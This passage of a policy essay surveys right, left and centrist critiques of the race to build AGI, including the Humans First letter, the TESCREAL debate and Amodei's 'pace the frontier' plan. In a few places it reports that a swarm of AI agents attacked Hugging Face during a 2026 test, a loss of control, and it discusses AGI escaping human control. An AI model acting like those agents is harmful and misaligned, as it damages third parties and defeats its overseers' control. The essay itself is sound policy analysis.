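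*A Conservative Approach to AGI*, published in the Claremont Institute's The American Mind, connects theology to the problem of AI alignment. Alignment means making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. The essay from the conservative California think tank calls the problem "original sin in silicon", arguing that machines will inherit the flaws of the people who make them. This is a good description of a model that picks up prejudice or deceit from human writing. It fits less well with another danger that researchers worry about, a system whose goals are unlike anything people have ever wanted.

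The essay recommends "stewardship" rather than a halt. It means that people should use technology responsibly for the sake of those who come after them, and it accepts that this could mean choosing not to build some capabilities. It also borrows the American founders' argument that people need government because they aren't angels, and that governments need limits because they consist of people. By the same reasoning, machines made by people would need limits too.

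Pope Leo XIV takes a similar middle position. In a post quoted by Chronicles, he wrote that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation, and asked AI's builders to develop moral judgement as part of their work. Andreessen replied with a meme that portrayed Leo as a tiresome scold, then deleted it after criticism. Many of the sceptics in Nicastro's account draw on Leo's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, and an encyclical is one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching. Vance is a convert to Catholicism, so he can't dismiss the Pope as easily as Andreessen did.

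Some conservatives think transhumanism is the wrong enemy. A reply to the 2025 conference in The American Conservative called it "a fringe notion" and said that conservatives had been looking for a new ideological enemy since communism. This is a fair criticism of Hawley's speech, which relied heavily on the biologist Julian Huxley's writing from 1957 to explain the motives of people working today. The transhumanist label also fits Verdon much better than Andreessen. The religious objection is stronger when it concerns what the machines would do to human life, because it then doesn't depend on what their makers secretly believe.

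### The Humans First letter

In May 2026 these groups asked Trump for a specific policy in a letter organised by the advocacy group Humans First and signed by more than 60 of his supporters. According to SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns*, the people behind it included Bannon and two former Tea Party activists, Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser. Kremer, who founded Women for Trump, chairs Humans First, and Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI. The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026) counted more than 30 pastors among the signers.

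In a letter, a conservative group asked Trump for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). The group compared the most powerful models to nuclear materials and aircraft, which companies can't sell without official permission. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their models for security reviews, but the group wanted the tests to be compulsory and officials to be able to refuse a release. SAN, citing Axios, reported that officials who favoured testing had not supported the power to refuse releases.

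The proposed rule would apply only before release, which would have been too late to prevent the attack that the Cato Institute analysed in August 2026, because it happened while a company was testing its systems. Aircraft regulators also have detailed standards for what makes a plane safe to fly, and no comparable standards exist for frontier models. Nor would the tests protect workers, since a model that passes a bioweapons test can still replace an accountant.

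Government approval of models also poses a political problem for populists, because the officials responsible would work for Trump. Kremer herself thinks he has "some bad people in his ear", as she said in The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI*. Populists who believe technology companies have captured the White House would be giving it the power to decide which of those companies can release a product.

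### Bannon and Sanders

On 15 September 2026 Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised the event. The assembly followed a declaration in March that Bannon had joined along with progressives, labour unions and faith groups. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the signers wanted humans to stay in charge of AI and companies to answer for the harm they cause.

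The two men agreed much more about the industry than about the remedy. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence and hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon told the audience "We're not doomers" and called for an end to exchanges of chips, technology and knowledge with China. A treaty would require some cooperation with Beijing, which Bannon wanted to cut off.

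Press accounts differ on whether Bannon wanted a pause. The Financial Times analysis in The Irish Times describes him as joining Sanders to demand one. In the interview behind NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he asked for immediate executive action and then a detailed system of regulation, but not for a halt to American development. The interview is better evidence because he explains his plan in his own words.

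Bannon is suspicious of the AI companies that now ask for regulation. He told NPR that new rules could give the biggest laboratories a "moat" against competitors and let them shift their financial risks onto the public. His argument resembles Andreessen and Horowitz's theory of regulatory capture, but he wants an agency something like the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran America's nuclear programme after 1946. That model fits poorly with his worry about capture, because the commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Congress abolished it in 1974, partly because those duties conflicted.

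### The reply about China

Accelerationists answer all of this by pointing to China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the same week that China would overtake America if Congress imposed a moratorium, and that losing the race would be "a threat to every single American". Trump accused people who wanted a slowdown of conspiring to help China. Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to a political group that supports Trump's AI policy, told the Financial Times that voters would change their minds after a Chinese "Sputnik moment", a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957.

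Bannon's answer is to slow China down first. "I want to shut it down," he told NPR, arguing that Chinese AI depends on American technology and that cutting it off would let the United States "take our time" over regulation. Security hawks likewise argue that export controls can gain time for safety, but Bannon wants to go much further. He would also expel Chinese nationals who work for American AI companies.

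Expelling Chinese AI researchers would probably help China by giving it the expertise that Bannon wants to deny it. A Carnegie Endowment study cited by NPR found that, of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions years later. America made the same mistake in 1955, when it deported Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology whom officials suspected of communism. He went on to lead China's missile programme.

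Other populists argue that rules can make America stronger. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, agrees that widespread use of AI is critical to American leadership, but argues that people won't adopt it until it deserves their trust. Bannon and other conservatives made a related argument in a letter to the administration, warning that letting AI companies use copyrighted work without permission would "bless our adversaries to do the same", according to Blaze Media's *Nazi SpongeBob, erotic chatbots*. If the United States wants China to respect its intellectual property, it has reason to enforce copyright law at home.

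Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbies for the AI Policy Network, wants speed in some areas and restraint in others. In written testimony to a House committee, Beall (2025) warned that superintelligence could create an existential crisis if any nation built it under present conditions. He proposed to "protect, promote, and prepare". *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025) proposes export controls, faster military use of AI, more openness between companies and government, and diplomacy with China. He would accept nationalising the AI companies if necessary. A nationalist can consistently support all of this, because a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten the nation as much as a foreign army would.

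Toscano questions the purpose of beating China. He told the 2025 conference that advocates of beating China ask Americans to give up everything, "including a happier future for your children and grandchildren". His objection is strongest against people who measure victory by market share, and weaker against Aschenbrenner, who fears a permanent dictatorship that would also ruin those grandchildren's future.

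Miller rejects the idea of a race altogether. He thinks America and China are "racing off a cliff" because a superintelligence would defeat whichever country built it. Once both governments understood this, he argues, neither would want to cheat on a ban.

Some simple mathematics shows how much this depends on their beliefs. Suppose that a government would gain W from a superintelligence it controlled and lose L from one it didn't, and that p is the probability of losing control. Even if its rival has stopped, the government does better by building one whenever

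(1 − p) × W > p × L.

If the loss would be nine times as large as the gain, the government should hold back when the risk of extinction is above 10%. Miller puts that risk well above 50%, so he sees no temptation to cheat. An official in Beijing or Washington who put it at 1% would go on building and would expect the other side to do the same. Miller's ban therefore needs either governments that share his pessimism or inspections strict enough to catch the ones that don't. His answer is to make building superintelligence shameful as well as illegal, but disgrace in America would do little to deter a Chinese laboratory whose government supported it.

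## The critique from the left

Left-wing critics share the populist right's suspicion of AI companies, but they also distrust the nationalism that Bannon and Hawley defend. They argue that the race with China protects the companies from democratic control. Some add that the drive to build AGI descends from eugenics. Some also argue that technology companies and the nationalist state have formed a new kind of alliance, which the harshest critics call "techno-fascism". These claims don't depend on one another, and the one about eugenics has the weakest support.

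### The race as a shield

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that American AI companies benefit from the race. The government supports them as national champions, and anyone who tries to hold them accountable appears to be harming the country. The companies may also come to seem too strategically important to fail, as the largest banks seemed too big to fail in 2008.

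The institute doesn't put all the blame on Trump. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had already tied AI to economic security, and the administration wanted to help the industry expand, under certain conditions. Trump increased the help and dropped the conditions. OpenAI has since claimed that even the freedom to train AI on copyrighted work is a matter of national security.

Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* uses Aschenbrenner as its main example. His essay compared the work of AI laboratories to the race for the atomic bomb, and the socialist magazine calls such stories a convenient shield against efforts to rein in the industry. It also reports that his $45 billion investment fund has collapsed. The collapse is embarrassing for him, but losing money on AI shares does not make him wrong about China.

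The best reply to this critique is that a claim can be both useful to companies and true. If the first country to build superintelligence would gain a lasting military advantage, it would do so no matter who profits. The critics' argument is therefore strongest when a law would hardly slow AI down. For example, opponents of the antitrust bills that Congress considered in 2022 warned about China, though those bills mostly concerned app stores, search results and online shops. A critic who wants strict rules on training frontier models can't dismiss warnings about China so easily.

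The race has also cost some companies money. The AI Now Institute concedes that it has become a "double-edged sword", because export controls closed off a huge market to Nvidia and angered the software company Oracle. Nvidia responded by promoting "sovereign AI", the idea that every country should have its own AI industry, which would give the company many more customers. Aschenbrenner, who took the race more seriously than most, expected the government to take over the development of superintelligence. The companies benefit more from a vague race, since a government that really believed it was in an arms race would want to control the companies developing AI.

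### Eugenics and TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, wanted to know why so many people in AI treat AGI as an obvious goal. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements that they think supplied the motive:

- **Transhumanism**, the wish to carry humanity beyond its natural limits, is the backbone of the bundle in Torres's account.
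- **Extropianism** was the first organised transhumanist movement, which became prominent in the early 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism** expects AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, wants humanity's successors to settle space and re-engineer the universe.
- **Rationalism** here means the community around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which studies how to reason better.
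- **Effective altruism** tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.
- **Longtermism** holds that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres published their main paper on the subject in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They explained the history in a public discussion, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. The first wave of eugenicists, in the early twentieth century, tried to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. Some of them then asked why humanity should stop at perfecting itself when it could become a superior species. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. A second wave, from the 1970s, put its hopes in genetic engineering and later in AI. Ben Goertzel, a leading modern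 cosmist, helped write the first book on AGI, published in 2007. Gebru says he wanted AGI to create posthumans.

In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres conclude that the old eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread in the movement to build AGI and result in systems that harm marginalised groups.

The history is mostly sound, but tracing a movement back to an idea doesn't show that its members accept that idea today. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem the e/acc notes cite, was a committed eugenicist who also invented much of modern statistics. A doctor who uses his methods to test a vaccine isn't endorsing eugenics. The same reasoning would also count against the left, since the British socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who helped shape the early Labour Party, favoured eugenics.

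Evidence of present attitudes would be much better, and Torres offers some. Torres, a former longtermist, told the Truthdig audience that several leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book notorious for its claims about race and intelligence. This counts against the people who cited him. But Torres's first article for Truthdig collected the most shocking cases, which can't show how common such views are among thousands of people. That would take a survey comparing them with other educated professionals.

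People covered by the acronym have responded in different ways. Andreessen seems to have enjoyed it. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) reports that his Twitter profile described him as a "TESCREAList" for a while. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complained that he had never met a cosmist.

Brennan gives the most careful reply in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan concedes that the concept helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state. For example, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think that human minds aren't unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But people who hold one of the seven beliefs often reject the others. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle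 Mars, and plenty of people who work on AI have never heard of any of these movements.

The label is also a poor guide to views on acceleration. Andreessen opposes any delay, while Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. Torres has called effective accelerationists' and effective altruists' visions of the future "more or less identical". That may be roughly right about the distant future, but the two groups oppose each other on what governments should do now.

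Longtermism in particular tends to favour delay. In the earlier example, a delay that led to 10 million deaths had to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 800 to be worthwhile. If the catastrophe would also prevent 10 trillion future lives, and those lives count as much as present ones, a cut of about 1 in a million is enough. Torres objects that this kind of arithmetic could excuse almost any harm to people alive today. Brennan answers that people who fear AI usually expect the danger within decades and think it fairly likely, so they can justify their concern without counting trillions of future people.

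Gebru and Torres have a better argument, one that doesn't depend on where the ideas behind AGI came from and that even Yudkowsky could accept. In the abstract of their paper, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they point out that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose against that purpose. Nobody can do the same for an "AGI" that is supposed to do everything, because there is no finite list of things to check. Companies can still test for particular dangers, such as help with bioweapons, but passing those tests wouldn't show that the system is safe in general.

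### Techno-fascism or techno-nationalism

Some on the left accuse the technology industry's leaders of fascism. e-flux's *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism* uses the phrase "techno-fascist right" for Musk, Thiel and Karp.

Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago who supports competitive markets, makes a fuller argument in Chicago Booth Review's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* (2025). He starts from the resemblance between Andreessen's manifesto and Marinetti's, but his main point is about incentives. He expects AI to cause severe social disruption, and thinks people who value technological progress above all else will want the losers kept quiet. An authoritarian government can do that, as British troops did to the Luddites, workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. Zingales admits he is guessing at motives. Companies could also try to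 buy the losers off, and OpenAI's Altman has funded a large study of basic income.

His definition of fascism is too broad. He borrows Franklin Roosevelt's description of it as private ownership of the government by an individual or a group. By that standard, the railway companies that dominated several American state governments in the late nineteenth century were fascist. Griffin's definition requires ultranationalism and a myth of national rebirth, and the investors who want to leave their countries and found new ones hardly meet it.

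The podcast replays a remark by Vance that is better evidence. In 2021 he advised Trump, if he returned to office, to fire every mid-level bureaucrat, replace them with loyalists and, if the courts objected, challenge the chief justice to enforce the ruling. Defying the courts attacks liberal limits on power, so the remark meets part of Griffin's definition of ultranationalism, and Vance now holds high office. But he was talking about the civil service, and the remark doesn't show that AI companies want a dictatorship. Opponents can also still vote out the politicians those companies support.

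Adrian Daub, a Stanford professor interviewed on Straight White American Jesus' *Governing Without Accountability* (2026), blames a much smaller group, a few billionaires such as Andreessen, Musk and Thiel. He thinks they have radicalised in a backlash against the MeToo movement and other social pressures, but that the technology world as a whole hasn't moved right. The historian Quinn Slobodian prefers a new word, "Muskism". In the European Center for Populism Studies' *For Musk and Muskism, Democracy Is Yesterday's Problem*, he describes it as selling "sovereignty as a service", where governments rent satellites, rocket launches and AI tools from a private company. This differs from historical fascism, in which the state gave orders to business.

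Nick Srnicek, a political economist at King's College London, offers the most useful version of the critique in his book *Silicon Empires*, because he explains the alliance by what the companies need. Silicon Valley used to favour free trade and the free movement of data. Building AI now takes vast amounts of land, water, minerals and electricity, and companies need a government that will secure supply chains, cut taxes and override local opposition. Srnicek thinks this has produced a right-wing techno-nationalism that is hostile to China and comfortable with state intervention. Public Seminar gives a detailed account of his argument.

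The companies' shift on military work fits his account. According to Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of AI at the start of 2024, and all had changed their positions within a year. Most of this happened before Trump returned to office, which suggests that money and geopolitics mattered more than his ideology.

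Srnicek also thinks the industry has split. Nvidia and Amazon sell infrastructure around the world, so they want open markets and calm diplomacy. Startups such as OpenAI depend more on a nationalist vision and would rather restrict foreign access to the best hardware. He argues that Washington's reversals on selling Nvidia's chips to China reflect a struggle between these factions, though most observers attribute them to Trump's erratic temperament.

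Srnicek's theory explains a good deal, but some important people don't take the side it predicts. Sacks made his career as a startup investor but supported the sales. Amodei runs a startup and opposes them, as the theory predicts, but his company's need for growth doesn't easily explain why he has also called for the whole industry to slow down. The theory leaves little room for sincere fear of China or of AI. The alliance is also less new than it looks, given Silicon Valley's early military contracts.

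The comparison with China strengthens Srnicek's case. From late 2020 the Chinese government fined its technology companies, blocked mergers and stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling $34 billion of shares. Beijing was willing to destroy a great deal of private wealth to make its companies obey, and Washington has done nothing comparable. Srnicek thinks the American arrangement is fragile and expects it to change, which is another reason to avoid a label that implies a settled regime.

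### What the left proposes instead

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues propose one of the more ambitious left-wing programmes for replacing the AI race. They are post-growth economists, who think rich countries should stop treating GDP as a goal and aim to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits. They argue that an AI system developed in an economy devoted to endless growth will learn to pursue endless growth too. They want to treat AI as a commons, a resource that people own and govern together, and to favour tools that people direct over agents that act by themselves.

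Post-growth economists also propose caps on resource use, because efficiency alone may not reduce it. If a new chip halves the electricity each query needs, but cheaper queries make people send three times as many, total electricity use rises by 50%. A cap prevents this, though it also rations a technology that might cure diseases. Andreessen would say that people will die because of the rationing, and the economists would have to show that the benefits they give up are small. They have a good reply to his faith in markets, which is that he expects an eighteenth-century economic system to manage a twenty-first-century technology.

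A moratorium on data centres is the left's most prominent practical demand. More than 230 environmental groups called for a national one in December 2025, three months before Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, and some communities have put local projects on the ballot. A moratorium is simple, and it is enforceable because a data centre is hard to hide. But unless the law distinguishes between them, it treats a hospital's computers much like those that train a frontier model. Companies could also build in the Gulf states instead. The demand divides the labour movement too, since many construction unions welcome the work.

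Public ownership would share the profits and give universities and small companies an alternative to the big ones. In 2025 California passed a law to plan CalCompute, a public cluster of computers for AI research. Sanders supported the principle behind the Trump administration's stake in Intel, arguing that taxpayers who subsidise a company deserve a return. The libertarian objection to that stake also applies to public ownership of AI. Federal ownership would give Trump control of the computers, which socialists who fear his use of surveillance may not want.

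The left has more detailed plans on jobs than the populist right. In October 2025 Sanders's staff on a Senate committee published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The forecast is weak because his staff produced it by asking ChatGPT which jobs AI could do. Sanders proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and a share of ownership for employees. These proposals don't depend on the forecast, but a tax on automation would also discourage machines that make dangerous work safer.

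O'Neill and colleagues favour a wealth tax and a universal basic income if AI replaces most labour, policies Hawley would reject. Unions have already won more modest protections. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 ended with a contract that lets studios use AI but bars them from crediting it as an author or forcing writers to use it. Such a contract protects people with a strong union, which most American office workers don't have.

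### Hype or danger

The left is divided over whether AI could cause human extinction. Gebru and her colleagues think the subject distracts from harms that are already happening, such as biased systems and exploited workers. DAIR's summary of the TESCREAL paper accuses the movement of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat warnings of doom as another form of hype, because a company that says its product might end the world is also advertising the product's power.

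Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence because he takes the danger literally. O'Neill and colleagues also take it seriously, citing a survey in which 38% of computer scientists put the chance of a catastrophe such as extinction at 10% or more. They quote the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who blames capitalism for the unemployment he expects from AI. Hinton has also warned repeatedly that AI could wipe out humanity, so he doesn't see the two concerns as competing.

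The hype theory explains why a chief executive might exaggerate the danger, but not why Sanders, who has nothing to sell, warns about it. It also doesn't fit the attack that AI systems carried out during testing in the summer of 2026. That attack came nowhere near causing extinction, but it was a real loss of control and did not benefit the company responsible. The theory's defenders are right that fear can produce bad laws, such as licences that only the largest companies can afford, but they can make that point without denying the danger.

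Torres regards the fear of extinction as part of a harmful ideology, but has written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the present rate. Torres therefore supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan replies that such a ban would need the threat of military force behind it, and criticises Torres for attacking Yudkowsky, who admits that it would. Sanders, who hopes for a treaty between Trump and Xi, at least identifies the two governments that would have to enforce a ban.

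## The critique from the centre

Most critics in the political centre don't want a permanent ban on superintelligence, and many share Vance's goal of keeping America ahead of China. But they think safety rules and agreements between rivals to slow down together would serve American security better than racing.

### The race under Biden

Democrats and Republicans differed little on the goal of staying ahead of China in AI. In January 2025, Axios described its background conversations with senior Biden officials and concluded that every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch", a line quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In his farewell address that week, Biden warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development.

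According to Transformer, this thinking took shape before ChatGPT. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Biden restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Many officials later came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate permanently. Aschenbrenner's essay relies on the same three ideas.

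Biden's officials disagreed with Vance about whether regulation would make America lose the race. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Earlier that year, Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, had argued that innovation should be the "north star" of AI policy but that it needed guardrails. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

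Some critics also reject the goal, including the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race "the most dangerous fiction". The centre's argument doesn't depend on this view. In its most thorough version, the premise is that countries are competing, and the question is whether deregulation helps any of them.

### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Governments that hold this belief plan to win first and regulate afterwards. Abiri argues that this plan makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation causes a serious delay, and winning adds more security than hasty development takes away.

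Abiri finds that leads fade quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one, the top American model's advantage over the top Chinese model fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though America had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to the spread of knowledge. Companies publish many of their models, researchers change employers, and people steal or leak what companies keep private. The cost of using a model of a given quality also fell 280-fold in about two years.

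These figures are weaker evidence than they look. People who ask a chatbot ordinary questions may not notice that one model is much better at hard research. Gaps on a fixed exam also have to shrink as both sides approach full marks, which probably explains part of the fall from 17.5 points to 0.3 on one general-knowledge test. By September 2026, Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominated the frontier and that China was too far behind for a slowdown to endanger Western leadership. Abiri's data also come from a period when people did most AI research. If AI systems take over that work, the leader could pull away in a way that past trends wouldn't predict.

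Abiri's best example on delay is China, which since 2023 has required security assessments before companies release chatbots to the public. Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months. The unregulated rival that some American companies fear is therefore partly imaginary. He also cites drug regulation, where the median American review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator more money and fixed deadlines. Companies that tested financial products in a British "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial scheme, won approval 40% faster than usual.

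These cases show that a good regulator is faster than a bad one, but not that it is faster than no regulator, which is the comparison accelerationists care about. One survey that Abiri cites as evidence about AI asked investors about "digital assets", a term that usually means cryptocurrencies. He also concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that well-designed rules can cost little, which is enough to undermine the claim that *any* regulation would lose the race.

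His argument about security looks at three periods, which he borrows from testimony that Dario Amodei gave the Senate in 2023:

- **The next year.** Cheap models help hostile states and criminals produce propaganda, scams and malicious software. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Abiri wants labels that record where a picture came from, disclosure of how platforms choose what to promote, and legal liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm.
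- **One to three years.** AI could help small groups make biological weapons. The defences he favours include tests of models before release and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall them.
- **Beyond three years.** AGI might escape control, and no government could correct the mistake afterwards. A country that hurries to build it also gives rivals something to steal.

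The argument is most persuasive about biological weapons, because a pathogen made with an American model could kill Americans whichever country was ahead. It is less persuasive about propaganda, because a Russian intelligence unit can use a model from anywhere. Rules for American platforms would still affect how far its fakes spread.

By the earlier inequality, hurrying is worthwhile if e × Δq > Δr. Abiri holds that Δq is small because rivals catch up, and Δr is large because dangerous capabilities spread. Someone can therefore agree with Vance about how bad a Chinese victory would be and still reject his policy. But if AI improves itself fast enough to make a lead permanent, Δq could be large after all. Abiri answers that nobody could recall an AGI that escaped control, so the rules have to come first. His answer explains why the disaster would be so bad, but not how much more likely hurrying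 would make it.

### The case for pacing together

A company that accepts all this still has a reason to keep racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly think they may need to slow down, but that slowing down alone would put any of them at too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back.

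On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signers at the letter's launch. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

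The signers' request was cautious. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, but they didn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. They said the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). Some went further in personal comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI feared that in an international race to the bottom "it is likely that no nation will win" (Deseret News, 2026).

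In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi described the letter as the most important open letter in years, partly because both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Its modest wording probably made those endorsements possible, but it also lets a company support the letter without promising to do anything differently.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. In 2023 he had told the Senate that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. He still had that worry, but two developments had changed how he weighed the risks. AI systems were beginning to help build their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The Cato Institute took the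 same attack as a reason for better test environments. Amodei thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside experts the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
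2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs government help, since competition law can forbid rivals to make such agreements.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make AI follow human intentions. That condition decides whether a delay is justified in the calculation about deaths from delay, and embedded evaluators could help establish whether companies were meeting it.

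Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later said, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

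Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese reaction was also hostile. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

### Whether rivals could check and trust one another

Verification is the hardest problem for any agreement between countries. Abiri notes that companies train models inside commercial data centres, and that a thief can copy a finished model like any other file. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of a system's abilities are imprecise.

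A simple example shows how good the checks would have to be. Suppose two countries each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Without inspections, both will race. Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, early enough for the other side to resume racing, so that both get 1. Cheating then gives an average of

4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p,

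which is less than 3 if p is greater than 1/3. Inspectors who catch cheats half the time would be good enough. But if a successful cheat would gain lasting dominance, worth 20 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch almost 90% of them.

The value of a secret lead therefore matters as much as the quality of the inspections. Abiri's claim that leads don't last, if true, makes an agreement much easier to keep. An agreement would be nearly impossible if both governments shared Aschenbrenner's belief in a decisive advantage, even if he were wrong.

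Supporters of pacing have a partial answer on verification. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, which inspectors could register and count, but it is harder to know what those chips are doing. The letter's signers admitted that the necessary tools don't exist, so the objection is a better reason to fund their development than to dismiss the letter. It does weaken the case for an immediate binding treaty.

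China could also refuse to take part, or sign and cheat. Amodei replies that democracies should slow down only within the limits of their lead, while they deny China advanced chips, guard their models against theft, and stop competitors from "distilling" them, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Amodei wants a year or two, but early in 2026 Yarvin put the American lead at six to eight months. If Yarvin was right, the democracies couldn't take a full year or two without China's cooperation. They would have more room if Alberto is right that China is far behind.

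Amodei's conditions also make the third step harder. A government that is behind has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it behind, especially from people trying to cut off its supply of chips. The *Global Times* had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the conflict it identified in the plan is real. China might still agree if its leaders came to fear losing control of AI more than remaining second.

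Rendall and colleagues argue that America should improve AI safety on its own as well as seek cooperation. They list three dangers in a race: America might lose, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of the winning system. A war could start if each side, unable to measure the other's AI, believed it would win, or if one side feared the other was about to disable its nuclear weapons. Work on controlling AI reduces the third danger even if China never signs an agreement.

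Abiri points to earlier successes. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California after a voluntary pause in some genetic experiments, agreed on levels of containment, and then resumed their work. More than thirty years later, nobody had reported harm to public health from it. The biologists had an easier task, however, because they were a small community and few of them had investors waiting for a return.

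### Who gains from the rules

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He also points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes the same tension.

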